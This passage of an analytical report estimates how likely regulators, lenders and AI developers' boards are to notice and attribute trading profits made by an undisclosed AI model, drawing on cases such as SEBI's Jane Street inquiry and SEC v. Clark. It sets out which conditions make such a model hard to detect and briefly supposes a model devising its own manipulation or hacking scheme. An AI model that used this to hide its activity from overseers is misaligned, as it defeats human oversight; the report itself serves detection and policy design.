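All of these cases came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often such profits are discovered. Suppose 1,000 traders make suspiciously large profits, 100 of them on political events and 900 on ordinary shares. If the press finds half of the political cases and 1% of the others, it will report 50 political cases and nine others. A reader would conclude that about 85% of such cases are political, when the true figure is 10%.

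The delays in the table are also biased, because slow discoveries may not have happened yet. A list drawn up in January 2026 would have included the Maduro bets, which were discovered within hours, but not the older pardon bets, which were still undiscovered. The average delay among known cases is therefore probably shorter than the average among all cases that will eventually surface, and it excludes profits that never do.

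Some publicised wins never happened. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Polymarket had paid social media users to film fake winning bets on copies of its website, according to Ars Technica's *Polymarket's viral videos showed people winning big, but the bets were fake* (2026). Indicator reports that the Journal's reporters began by investigating trades on Polymarket's blockchain.

Researchers could use the same blockchain to avoid the selection problem. They could list every wallet that made more than, say, $300,000, including those nobody had written about, and count how many appeared in the press within a month. This would show how often the press notices profits of that size, at least on Polymarket. For US shares and options, only regulators have records complete enough to attempt the same count.

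## Whether an inquiry would find the AI behind the profits

When a regulator notices an unfamiliar firm's profits and asks for records, its staff will begin with explanations they have seen before. A secret AI model probably isn't one of them, and they may reach a satisfactory answer without considering it.

### Seven explanations

The firm may have been lucky, for example by betting borrowed money on a rising market. It may have traded on inside information, manipulated prices, or used hackers. In 2015 US authorities charged a ring that had stolen press releases from newswire companies before publication and made about $100 million by trading on them. The profits may also be fake, as Madoff's were.

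If none of these fits, the firm may be good at quantitative trading, which uses statistics and computer programs to find patterns in market data. Or it may have an AI model far better than any that outsiders know about.

An investigator can weigh these explanations with Bayes' rule, starting with a rough probability for each and multiplying it by how often that explanation would produce the evidence. Imagine 1,000 unfamiliar firms that have each made a few hundred million dollars in their first year. Brokers confirm that a firm's trades and cash are real. Its gains came steadily from thousands of small trades, which didn't cluster before news. Nobody has data on how common each explanation is, so the figures below are only illustrations.

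| Explanation | Firms at the start | Share that would show this evidence | Firms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Ordinary quantitative skill | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| Inside information | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Fraud | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Hacking | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Undisclosed AI | 5 | 60% | 3 |

About 102 firms are left, and three of them have an undisclosed AI. The evidence has raised the probability that a firm has one from 0.5% to about 3%, but an investigator who attributes the profits to ordinary skill will still be right 88% of the time.

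The explanations also overlap more than the table shows. A model might devise its own scheme to make money by manipulating a price or breaking into a computer. An investigator who proved manipulation would have a case to bring and little reason to ask whether an AI had designed the scheme.

### Telling a hidden model from ordinary skill

Some facts about the firm would help more than its trading record. The percentages here are illustrations too.

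| Evidence | Firms with a hidden model | Other firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in several unrelated markets within months | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Fewer than 20 staff | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Very heavy computing use | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Owners or managers from an AI developer | 50% | 1% | 50 |

Conventional trading firms usually enter new markets slowly and hire specialists for each, because a method that predicts share prices may be useless for electricity or wheat. It would be very odd for a dozen people to succeed at all three within half a year. Heavy computing use would be much weaker evidence of an AI, since many trading firms now buy huge amounts of computing power.

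The first three facts multiply the odds of a hidden model by 6 × 3 × 1.5, or 27, which raises its probability from 3% to 45%. A tie to an AI developer would raise it to almost 98%. These estimates are too high, because multiplying assumes that the facts are independent, and a firm with few staff is likely to rely on computers whatever its methods. If the first three facts multiplied the odds by only 9, the probabilities would be 21% without the tie and 93% with it. If the investigator also started from a probability of 0.3% instead of 3%, they would fall to about 3% and 58%.

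The tie to a developer matters most in every version, and brokers' account files often show it.

A trading firm's tie to an AI developer isn't conclusive, though. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that had used machine learning for years before DeepSeek existed. An investigator would still need to establish which model chose the trades and whether the public already knew about that model.

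### What authorities can demand

In the United States, officials' powers depend partly on whether the firm is registered. SEC examiners can inspect the books of a registered broker or investment adviser without suspecting wrongdoing. An AI developer that trades only its own cash is normally neither. The SEC would generally need a formal investigation into a possible violation to compel answers from it, and a large profit isn't itself a violation.

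A subpoena can cover emails, testimony under oath, payroll, cloud-computing bills, source code and a trading program's logs. An individual may refuse to give answers that could be incriminating, but a company can't withhold its records on that ground. Knowingly lying to federal investigators is a crime, so a direct question about what chose the trades and who built it could settle the matter quickly. Tax inspectors or lenders might not ask such a question, but officials investigating insider trading probably would, because they need to know why the trader bought.

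#### Regulation AT

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have made some firms that trade futures by algorithm register with the agency and keep their source code open to inspection without a subpoena. JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* describes the code requirement as one of the two flaws that most troubled the industry. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret and feared it would leak. A 2016 revision required the commissioners to approve requests for code, but did little to reassure the firms.

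CFTC commissioners voted 3–2 on June 25, 2020 to withdraw Regulation Automated Trading, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), a report by FIA, the futures industry's trade group. In its formal notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the agency rejected source-code disclosure without a subpoena and chose to rely on broad principles for exchanges. The law firm Morgan Lewis confirms that the principles contain no source-code requirement. The CFTC can still subpoena code in an investigation.

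Regulation AT might have helped an inspector find a hidden model. The code would probably have included a program that sent market data to the model and turned its replies into orders. The inspector couldn't have learned from the code why the model chose those trades, because a large model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like instructions. For showing that an AI made the trades, logs and computing bills may be just as useful as code, and much easier to understand.

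#### European and Indian rules

EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to notify their regulators. A regulator may then ask a firm to describe the nature of its strategies, its trading limits and its tests. The firm could truthfully answer that it uses machine learning to forecast share prices over several days, as many firms do. The duty to notify may not apply where people place the orders that a model recommends, because trading counts as algorithmic only if a computer sets details of the order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement.

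India's rules require more. Brokers need an exchange's approval for trading algorithms, and the exchange can ask about the strategy during an investigation. A provider that offers algorithms to small investors without revealing their logic must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each one. Since 2019, brokers have also had to report the AI and machine-learning systems they use or offer, and describe how these work. But a foreign fund or AI developer that is only a broker's client doesn't have to file that report.

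| Rule | Must anyone describe the trading method? |
|---|---|
| US subpoena | Yes, if investigators ask |
| Regulation AT, withdrawn | The firm would have had to show its source code on request |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | In general terms, if the regulator asks |
| Indian exchange approval | The exchange can ask for the strategy |
| Indian rules for hidden-logic retail algorithms | Yes, in a research report that the provider keeps |
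| Indian AI reporting | Yes, for brokers' own systems |

### Jane Street in India

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), started examining Jane Street's trades in April 2024, after reading press reports of the firm's lawsuit against Millennium, which revealed the profits from Jane Street's Indian options strategy. SEBI gives this account in its interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India reproduced as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI has spent more than two years on the case.

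Jane Street met SEBI that August and explained the trades in writing. The National Stock Exchange finished its own examination in November. In December SEBI noticed that certain firms were consistently taking by far the largest risks on days when options expired, and set up a team to investigate. The exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025 to stop certain trading patterns. SEBI says the firm continued, and on July 3 the regulator barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market.

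The firm had made far more than the lawsuit suggested. The press had reported about $1 billion for 2023, while SEBI counted ₹365 billion between January 2023 and March 2025. Fortune (2025) puts that total at $4.3 billion and the amount SEBI ordered the firm to hand over at $570 million. Other dollar figures below use the same exchange rate, about ₹85 to the dollar.

#### How SEBI reconstructed the trades

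SEBI ranked days by Jane Street's profit on options on the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. From the 30 most profitable days, it took those on which options expired and examined the trading minute by minute. It ended up with 18 days, including one from its earlier review. SEBI used profits to decide where to look, but stated that trading profits by themselves are "certainly not an indication of any illegality".

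The best day was January 17, 2024, when the firm made about $87 million on these options. SEBI alleges that it worked like this:

1. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought about $515 million of bank shares and futures on them. In all but one of the companies it accounted for 15–25% of the trading, which held up the index.
2. While the index was higher than it would otherwise have been, the firm used options to build a bet on a fall. The bet was equivalent to selling about $3.8 billion of the shares.
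3. From 11:49 a.m. it sold nearly all the shares and futures at a loss, which pushed the index down and made the options more valuable.

Options trading that day was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares. A firm could therefore move the index in the smaller market and profit in the much larger one. SEBI found the same pattern on 15 of the 18 days. It alleges that on the other three, Jane Street traded heavily near the close to move the index that determined the options' payouts. Over the 18 days, the firm made about $527 million on the options and lost about $24 million on the shares and futures.

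One of SEBI's measures exaggerates Jane Street's effect on prices. For each trade in ICICI Bank shares, SEBI calculated the change in price from the previous trade. These changes added up to +₹1,653 for Jane Street's trades that morning and −₹1,659 for everyone else's, although the share started at ₹994 and fell by about ₹6. A buyer who repeatedly pays the asking price while others sell at the bid price will build up a large total even if the share price doesn't change.

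The square-root law gives a more believable figure. The firm bought about 23% of the ICICI shares traded while it was buying. If the share typically moves 2% a day, buying that much would raise the price by about 1%, or ₹10. A similar rise in the whole index would be worth about $38 million on a $3.8 billion options position, so the alleged scheme makes financial sense even with the smaller figure.

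#### The defence and the current status

Jane Street says this was ordinary index arbitrage, buying whichever of two related assets was relatively cheap and selling the other. Arbitrage like this does move prices, because it pushes the two assets' prices back together. But it is harder to explain why the options position on January 17 was more than seven times the purchases of shares and futures, since the two sides of an arbitrage should be roughly equal.

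SEBI lifted the ban in July 2025 after Jane Street put the money in escrow, and the National Stock Exchange of India told its members that exchanges would keep monitoring the firm closely. Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for more documents. The firm claimed that earlier surveillance reports had cleared it, according to Kochuveedan (2026) in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*. It also argued that bank shares had sometimes moved against its positions.

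At an October 2026 hearing, SEBI's lawyer said Jane Street had still not clearly explained how it traded. He or she added that the July 2025 order would "probably be vacated" if the firm could show that it hadn't manipulated the market (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). On October 21 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, and SEBI said it was still investigating (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026).

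The options profits on the 18 days come to about an eighth of what Jane Street made in India over the period. SEBI says it has yet to investigate the other days, so it has not yet publicly explained most of the money. SEBI inferred the design of the firm's trading systems from the repeated pattern of buying and selling, so it could have written almost the same order if a hidden model had chosen the same trades.

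### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund has been famous for its profits for decades. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as about 66% a year before fees. Outsiders know roughly how Renaissance did it. Its founder, the mathematician Jim Simons, hired scientists, including two speech-recognition researchers from IBM who later ran the firm, to find faint patterns in prices. The details are still secret, and nobody is known to have matched the results.

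In July 2014 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on Renaissance's arrangements with Barclays and Deutsche Bank. The banks held portfolios of shares, Renaissance directed the trading in them, and its Medallion fund held options on their value. Medallion exercised the options after more than a year and treated the gains as long-term, which are taxed at a lower rate, although shares often stayed in the portfolios only very briefly. The subcommittee estimated that this had avoided $6.8 billion of tax on about $34 billion of profits.

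Senators publicly questioned Renaissance's co-chief executive about taxes. To judge the tax question, they needed to know who controlled the portfolios and how quickly the shares changed hands, but not how the firm chose the shares. In 2021, current and former Renaissance executives settled with the tax authorities for what The Wall Street Journal reported could be as much as $7 billion.

SEBI examined Jane Street's trades in detail because their effect on prices was the alleged offence. In Medallion's case, the authorities could collect billions without examining the trades in that way. In both cases, investigators addressed the legal question that had prompted the inquiry and did not need to identify the source of the forecasts.

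The Medallion fund also makes a hidden AI model easier for investigators to overlook. It is a well-known example of a secretive group of scientists making steady profits that outsiders can't explain, without an AI breakthrough.

### SEC v. Clark

The case of Christopher Clark, a mortgage broker, tested how far suspicious trading can prove insider trading. On December 9, 2016, Clark took $4,000 from his wife's retirement account and bought call options on CEB, where his brother-in-law, William Wright, was a senior accountant. The same day, CEB's board agreed to go ahead with merger talks at $77 a share. Clark borrowed against his car to keep buying options until the merger became public on January 5. He spent $33,050 and made $245,230. Within a week of the announcement, FINRA began investigating trades made before it.

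The SEC sued both men in 2020. Its *Christopher Clark and William Wright* (2020) put the alleged profits at $296,000, which evidently included those of Clark's son. Wright settled. At Clark's trial in December 2021, the judge stopped the case before the defence presented its evidence because he saw nothing from which a jury could infer that Clark had received inside information. In *The SEC is pushing the limits of insider trading enforcement*, the defence lawyers deNeve and Quinn (2022) called the ruling a serious blow to the SEC's use of data analytics.

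That ruling stood for only 14 months. In *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Christopher Clark* (2023), Quattlebaum wrote for a unanimous appeals court that a jury could reasonably have inferred a tip. Wright was in almost constant contact with a close friend who knew about the merger. Clark had bought CEB calls only once before, years earlier, and had lied to the FBI about discussing the trades with his son. The court added that a jury could also have found for Clark. DeNeve now called the reversal "almost a gift to the commission", according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets Lose Defense to Data-Based Insider Trading Probes* (2023). Clark settled that November, shortly before a second trial, according to Law360's *SEC v. Christopher Clark*.

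The size of the return was one of the weaker pieces of evidence. Clark multiplied his stake by about eight, and up to one in eight fairly priced bets could do as well. He had also made 18 earlier bets that CEB's shares would fall, and they fell 15 times. Tossing a coin would match that about once in 265 attempts, so many traders in a large market would do it by luck. The case was strong enough for a jury because Clark's trades were consistent with information from a plausible source, his brother-in-law.

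A hidden model's trades would have no such relative behind them. In *Responding To Fraud Charges Based On Trade Data Analytics*, Barkow and Riely (2021) advise defence lawyers to ask whether a pattern points only to fraud or would also fit a trader who was "just being lucky or good". Riely helped start the SEC's Market Abuse Unit. He and Barkow say that many cases based on trade data analytics end during the investigation because further work disproves the original theory. An inquiry into a hidden model's profits could easily end that way, with the traders cleared and the model still unknown.

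A trader accused of insider trading has a strong reason to reveal the AI model, because its dated forecasts can be used to show that there was no tip. Investigators may be most likely to learn of the AI when they suspect the wrong offence and press hard enough that the trader prefers disclosure to a trial.

### When every trading firm uses AI

As AI becomes common in trading, officials are more likely to consider it as an explanation for outsized profits. Reports that developers keep powerful models for themselves also make a secret model seem less far-fetched. But dozens of ordinary firms will also tell these officials that AI chooses their trades, so officials will usually accept "we use AI" as an answer and ask nothing more.

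Heavy computing use is already much weaker evidence of a hidden model than it once was. If only 5% of other trading firms used very large amounts of computing, finding such use at a firm would multiply the odds that it had a hidden model by 18. At the 60% assumed earlier, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. Widespread AI use probably makes a secret model harder to prove, even though it makes one easier to imagine. Investigators would have to ask which model a firm uses, who built it and whether anyone else can buy it.

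Officials have had more practice with firms that exaggerate their use of AI than with firms that hide it. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they didn't. Advisers gain customers by exaggerating their AI, so the agency has had good reason to check their claims. A developer that trades its own money has no customers to attract, so it lacks this reason to publicize its AI.

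### What AI developers must disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regularly send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but not when they use one only internally.

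SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with making weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The law might therefore cover a model that stole over $1 billion, but it would not cover lawful trading profits of that size. A developer could comply with the law without disclosing that it traded.

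New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also deals with severe harm. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that developers put on the market. According to its preamble, its duties for general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing others with a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Trading the company's own money would probably qualify for this exemption.

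Ordinary company law may produce more information, because a listed developer must explain important changes in its published results. But if the company had $50 billion of revenue, $1 billion of trading gains would equal only 2% of that, and might appear under investment income with little explanation. If an investor asked about the gains, the company couldn't lawfully give a misleading answer, but it wouldn't normally have to describe the model.

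Employees would know much more than these reports contain, but the law gives them limited help in disclosing it. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the penalties when a tip leads to more than $1 million in sanctions for a securities violation. An employee who revealed lawful trading would probably earn no reward, might not be protected under either SB 53 or the SEC's whistleblower rules, and could be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

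## A worked assessment from one million to ten billion dollars

A hypothetical company starts trading US shares in early January with $1 million. It has a dozen staff and three equal owners, two of whom work for an AI developer. An unreleased AI model chooses the trades. The company takes no outside money, doesn't borrow, earns 30% a month before tax and reinvests everything. An outside assessor knows none of this at the start.

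At 30% a month, capital takes ln K ÷ ln 1.3 months to grow by a factor of K, so each tenfold increase takes 8.8 months. The company passes $10 million in its ninth month, $100 million after about 18 months, $1 billion after about 26 and $10 billion after about 35.

The assessor can start with what Brown calls a speed limit on compounding, which comes from John Kelly's 1956 work on how much a bettor with a given edge should stake for the fastest growth. With the best possible amount of borrowing, the logarithm of capital grows each year by half the square of the annual Sharpe ratio. In Brown's example, an AI portfolio with a ratio of 0.8 can be expected to grow by at most 17% in half a year. Growth of 30% a month needs a ratio of at least 2.5, and at that minimum the results would swing violently. If this company's daily results typically vary by only 1.2%, its ratio is about 17, and anyone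 with the daily figures could rule out luck within two months, even if they had found the company by searching a million accounts.

### Where the constant rate breaks down

To make 30% in 21 trading days, the company has to earn 1.26% a day after costs. Suppose the model picks ten stocks each day, each with $1 billion of daily trading and typical daily moves of 2%. The company puts a tenth of its money into each stock and sells it the next day. By the square-root law, with a constant of 1, buying and selling together cost about 2.7% times the square root of the company's share of daily volume. With $1 million, the trades must therefore return 1.28% a day before costs.

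| Capital | Share of each stock's daily volume | Cost of price impact per trade | Monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.01% | 0.03% | 30% |
| $10 million | 0.1% | 0.08% | 28% |
| $100 million | 1% | 0.27% | 24% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 0.84% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 100% | 2.67% | a loss |

The constant rate is roughly believable up to $100 million and implausible by $1 billion. The company would earn the most, $93 million a month, by trading about $1 billion a day and leaving the rest idle. It would reach $1 billion after about 34 months and $10 billion after about 11 years.

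A better model would raise this ceiling to about $930 million a month if it found 100 such shares a day. With only ten shares a day, the company could make about $800 million a month if impact were as low as the bias-corrected estimate for Apple. With 100 shares a day and the lower impact, it would earn about $2.3 billion a month on $10 billion, still short of the required $3 billion.

Situational Awareness's forced sale, at a discount of about 10%, is a rough real-world check. Citadel resold over 80% of the portfolio in nearly 100 block trades, according to 金融界's *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行 调查暴亏的AI对冲基金Situational Awareness* (2026). A distressed seller in a falling market accepts a larger discount than usual, but this company would have to trade on a similar scale every day.

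### Who would notice at each size

| Capital | Profit per month | Who would probably notice | Evidence | Delay after reaching this size | First suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $300,000 | Possibly the broker | Gains that don't fit the account papers | Two to six months | Luck or a tip |
| $10 million | $3 million | The broker, possibly a market maker | Daily gains, and prices that rise after its purchases | One to three months | Leaked information |
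| $100 million | $30 million | Brokers, market makers, some rivals | 1% of the volume in ten shares a day | Weeks | Unusually good quantitative trading |
| $1 billion | $300 million | Exchanges, FINRA, much of the industry | 10% of the volume in ten shares a day | Days | Manipulation |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | Almost everyone in finance | Profits close to Jane Street's revenue | Days | Fake profits, then AI |

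The percentages below are this report's estimates, not measured frequencies. Each range gives the chance that the event happens within a year if the company stays at that size and pays out its profits, which separates the effect of size from that of time. The figures for $1 billion and $10 billion assume the 30% return despite price impact.

| Capital | Notice | Inquiry | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
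| $1 million | 15–45% | 1–4% | under 0.5% |
| $10 million | 40–75% | 3–12% | under 2% |
| $100 million | 75–95% | 10–35% | 2–8% |
| $1 billion | 95–99% | 40–75% | 10–35% |
| $10 billion | over 99% | 85–98% | 35–75% |

At $1 million, only the broker sees the whole record. The range for notice is wide because brokers differ in how often they compare an account's results with its opening paperwork. An inquiry is unlikely because the trades don't cluster before news and no lender is involved. Attribution would probably require someone at the company to talk.

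At $10 million, the company has already registered as a large trader, but the registration doesn't show its profits. A dealer that knew which orders were the company's and tracked prices for a day after each one could tell skill from luck after about 22 independent trades. On an exchange, the dealer wouldn't know whose orders they were, so someone would probably notice the company, but that is far from certain. A broker might file a suspicious activity report, and a few of these reports lead to questions. Officials who ask would look for a leak, find none and usually stop.

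At $100 million, the company makes $360 million a year and has probably dealt with several brokers and market makers. At least one of them has very likely flagged it. Regulators still have no obvious offence to investigate, so the estimated chance of an inquiry remains low. If the company kept growing, its first Form 13F would appear about eight months later, when it had about $800 million. Attribution is possible mainly because the broker's records name the owners, and someone might look up where they work.

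At $1 billion, the company buys a tenth of the day's trading in ten stocks and sells it all the next day. That pattern alone could set off an alert for manipulation. Some trading firms might also lose tens of millions of dollars, and Susquehanna went to court over $70 million. The inquiry range stops at 75% because an exchange could decide that the trades were honest without asking the company to explain them. Investigators who did ask would learn about the owners' jobs early, but they could still accept "we use machine learning" as an answer.

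A company with $10 billion and a dozen staff would make about $9 billion a quarter. That is about two-fifths of the $22 billion trading haul that *'Hard to call the peak'* (Norman, 2026) reported for Wall Street's top banks in October. Regulators, tax authorities, journalists and legislators would want to know how, and an inquiry would start within a year unless officials thought they had no legal basis for one. Many people would guess that an AI was responsible, but attribution requires an outsider to establish that the model was undisclosed and had produced the profits. The attribution range is wide because the company's lawyers could delay that for more than a year.

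### If the profits came just before major news

Now suppose the company makes the same money from a few trades a month, each placed shortly before an announcement that moves prices. It still trades only on the model's forecasts.

Small sums could then lead to an inquiry, as about $55,000 did in the Balli case. Kalshi, a US prediction market, reported that a federal teleprompter operator seemed to have made about $90,000 from trades on the president's speeches, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*. The CFTC later ordered him to pay $172,000 and barred him from trading for three years.

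Larger sums attract attention even faster. On March 23, 2026, traders sold oil futures covering at least 6 million barrels within two minutes, more than 8.5 times the usual volume, according to Anadolu Agency's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading*. About 15 minutes later, President Trump called off threatened strikes on Iran, and oil fell by up to 14%. Bloomberg's *Senators Push CFTC to Probe Oil Trading Before Trump Iran News* (2026) reports that the next day the White House warned its staff about trading on confidential information. Another bet, of about $950 million, preceded a ceasefire announcement on April 7. By mid-April the CFTC was investigating and had asked both exchanges involved for data, according to the Miami Herald's *US probes suspicious oil trades made before Trump pivots*.

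That inquiry began within about three weeks but hasn't produced a public explanation. CFTC analysts identified participants and referred the March trades to the enforcement division. According to Anadolu Agency, a senior adviser to the chairman then reportedly had the referral retracted, and an official said the agency needed a broader, international review. TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* puts the whole series of trades at more than $2.6 billion and notes that the CFTC's staff has shrunk by 22%. In November the agency still described the investigation as open, and neither report names a trader.

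| Capital | Notice | Inquiry | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40–75% | 25–60% | 1–6% |
| $10 million | 80–95% | 60–90% | 3–15% |
| $100 million | 97–99% | 85–97% | 8–30% |
| $1 billion | over 99% | 90–98% | 15–45% |
| $10 billion | over 99% | 95–99% | 30–70% |

These are also the author's estimates. Notice and inquiry rise most at the smaller sizes because the timing of the trades suggests a familiar crime. The top of the $1 million ranges applies only if the company repeats the pattern often enough for the SEC's searches to find it. Attribution also rises, because traders accused of using a leak have a strong reason to reveal the model. It rises much less than inquiry because investigators may spend a year looking for an informant, or drop the case when they can't find one. At $10 billion, the attribution range is slightly lower than in the original case because a leak would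 be a competing explanation to AI.

The largest size is also the least plausible. A $500 million short position in oil earns about $70 million if the price falls 14%, so the company would need more than 40 trades like that each month to make $3 billion.

### If the profits were inside an established trading firm

Suppose instead that a firm like Jane Street secretly has the model and gives it its own pool of capital. Jane Street's revenue for January to July 2026 was over $40 billion, even after a $15 billion loss in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). The firm must therefore have averaged over $9 billion a month in the other six months. An extra $300 million a month would not stand out among swings that large, and even an extra $3 billion might pass for a good month.

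| Model's capital | Notice | Inquiry | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | under 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| $10 million | under 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| $100 million | 1–4% | under 2% | under 1% |
| $1 billion | 5–20% | 2–10% | 1–5% |
| $10 billion | 30–60% | 10–30% | 3–15% |

These estimates, again the author's, cover only the model's profits, not the firm's other trading. At the three smallest sizes, the extra profit is too small for an outsider to distinguish from the firm's other profits. At $1 billion, rivals might notice that a strategy had stopped making money, and at $10 billion, lenders and analysts might ask why the firm was doing so much better than its peers. An inquiry would still need some other trigger, such as a suspicious price move. Attribution would depend mostly on employees, because the firm already has respectable explanations for large profits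 and heavy computing use.

A pay dispute like the one in Hedgeweek's *Point72 quant claims $30m withheld amid AI code theft dispute* could expose such profits by revealing how much a model had earned. That dispute is between the hedge fund and a former analyst at its quantitative trading arm.

Jane Street's bond documents may also become less revealing. The firm has been moving debt to private lenders and paying much higher interest in return for less public disclosure, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*.

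### Which assumptions matter most

The following estimates, also the author's, show how the original company's chances at $1 billion change when one assumption changes.

| Change | Notice | Inquiry | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95–99% | 40–75% | 10–35% |
| Price impact cuts profits to $93 million a month | 80–95% | 20–45% | 5–20% |
| Forecasts take a month to come true | 85–97% | 30–60% | 7–25% |
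| The company borrows heavily | 97–99% | 60–90% | 12–40% |
| No owner or employee has worked for an AI developer | 95–99% | 40–75% | 3–12% |
| The profits are inside an established firm | 5–20% | 2–10% | 1–5% |
| An employee tells a regulator about the model | over 99% | 70–95% | 70–95% |

An employee who talks affects the chance of attribution most, while moving the profits inside an established firm has the largest effect on the chances of notice and inquiry. Borrowing makes an inquiry more likely because lenders can demand answers, though they usually ask about collateral.

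A tie to an AI developer matters a great deal, but its weight depends on such ties being rare, which is the assumption most likely to go out of date. In the earlier example, a tie raised the chance of a hidden model from 21% to 93% because only 1% of other firms had such a tie. If 10% did, the chance would rise only to 58%.

Such ties are becoming common. McMurray, in *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research left*, describes the fuss over quantitative researchers leaving for Anthropic and OpenAI. These moves mean that many trading firms have former colleagues at the two companies. 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026) notes that Jane Street has invested in both Anthropic and the data centre operator CoreWeave. If investigators treated every such tie as suspicious, they would soon have to investigate most of the industry.

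### What a regulator, a lender and a board could combine

**A regulator** could match trading profits in the Consolidated Audit Trail with brokers' records of owners and employers, and add the CFTC's daily futures reports. Suppose AI developers employ 20,000 people with brokerage accounts. If the regulator flagged every account with a test statistic of at least 3 after a year, luck alone would produce 27 false alarms. A threshold of 4 would produce fewer than one, but an account with a true Sharpe ratio of 3 would take about 21 months to reach it. The hypothetical company's record would pass either threshold within a month, and the ownership records would connect the company to the two employees.

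Many of these employees own AI shares, so the regulator would first have to subtract the gains from any boom. Even if the statistics work, the loss of privacy is large. The government would be monitoring 20,000 people's savings because of where they work, and rebuilding part of the personal database that the SEC has just removed.

Relying on tips would intrude on far fewer people. The CFTC awarded more than $11 million to 14 whistleblowers in November, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). A legislature could protect, and perhaps reward, people who report an undisclosed model, even when the trading was legal. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, and true ones could expose trade secrets, so the agency would need staff who could check each report confidentially.

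**A lender** could check whether a client's returns across all its brokers fit its stated strategy, headcount and owners. It could then ask the few clients whose returns didn't fit which model chose their trades, who built it and whether anyone else could buy it. Suppose a bank has 500 hedge fund clients, 5% have returns that their strategy doesn't explain, and a fifth of those have fewer than 20 staff. The bank would question five clients a year, and probably none would have a hidden model.

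Asking every client that uses AI would be much less productive. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reports that trading firms are setting up their own AI laboratories, so the answer "we built it ourselves" will often be true. Clients would also be giving valuable secrets to a bank whose other customers might profit from them. The bank would have to keep the answers from its trading and sales staff, and some clients would leave anyway.

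**An AI developer's board** has the best evidence, because it can find out which unreleased models exist and who uses them. It could compare usage logs with employees' brokerage statements, which many financial firms already require, and with the company's own investment accounts. Suppose 1,000 employees can use an unreleased model and each asks it about 20 listed companies a year. If one question in 200 falls within a week of that employee's own trade in the same shares, the check will produce 100 innocent matches a year. Adding a test for unusual profits would remove nearly all of these false alarms, because among 100 such employees, luck would produce a test statistic of at least 3 only about once every seven years.

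Customers' bills are weaker evidence of hidden trading. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, describes Situational Awareness's spending of about $18 million a year on Anthropic's public models. A developer that searched its bills for hidden trading would find many similar customers with nothing to hide. Reading their prompts would also violate the privacy these businesses pay for.

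Boards have a legal reason to watch their own staff, since US authorities have already brought an insider trading case over prediction markets against a Google employee (Law360, *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*). But employees may reasonably fear that a company would use the same logs to find whistleblowers. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). A board could limit that risk by having an outside auditor match trades to model use and see no other data. The auditor would also have to report to a regulator, because the board itself may have approved the trading.
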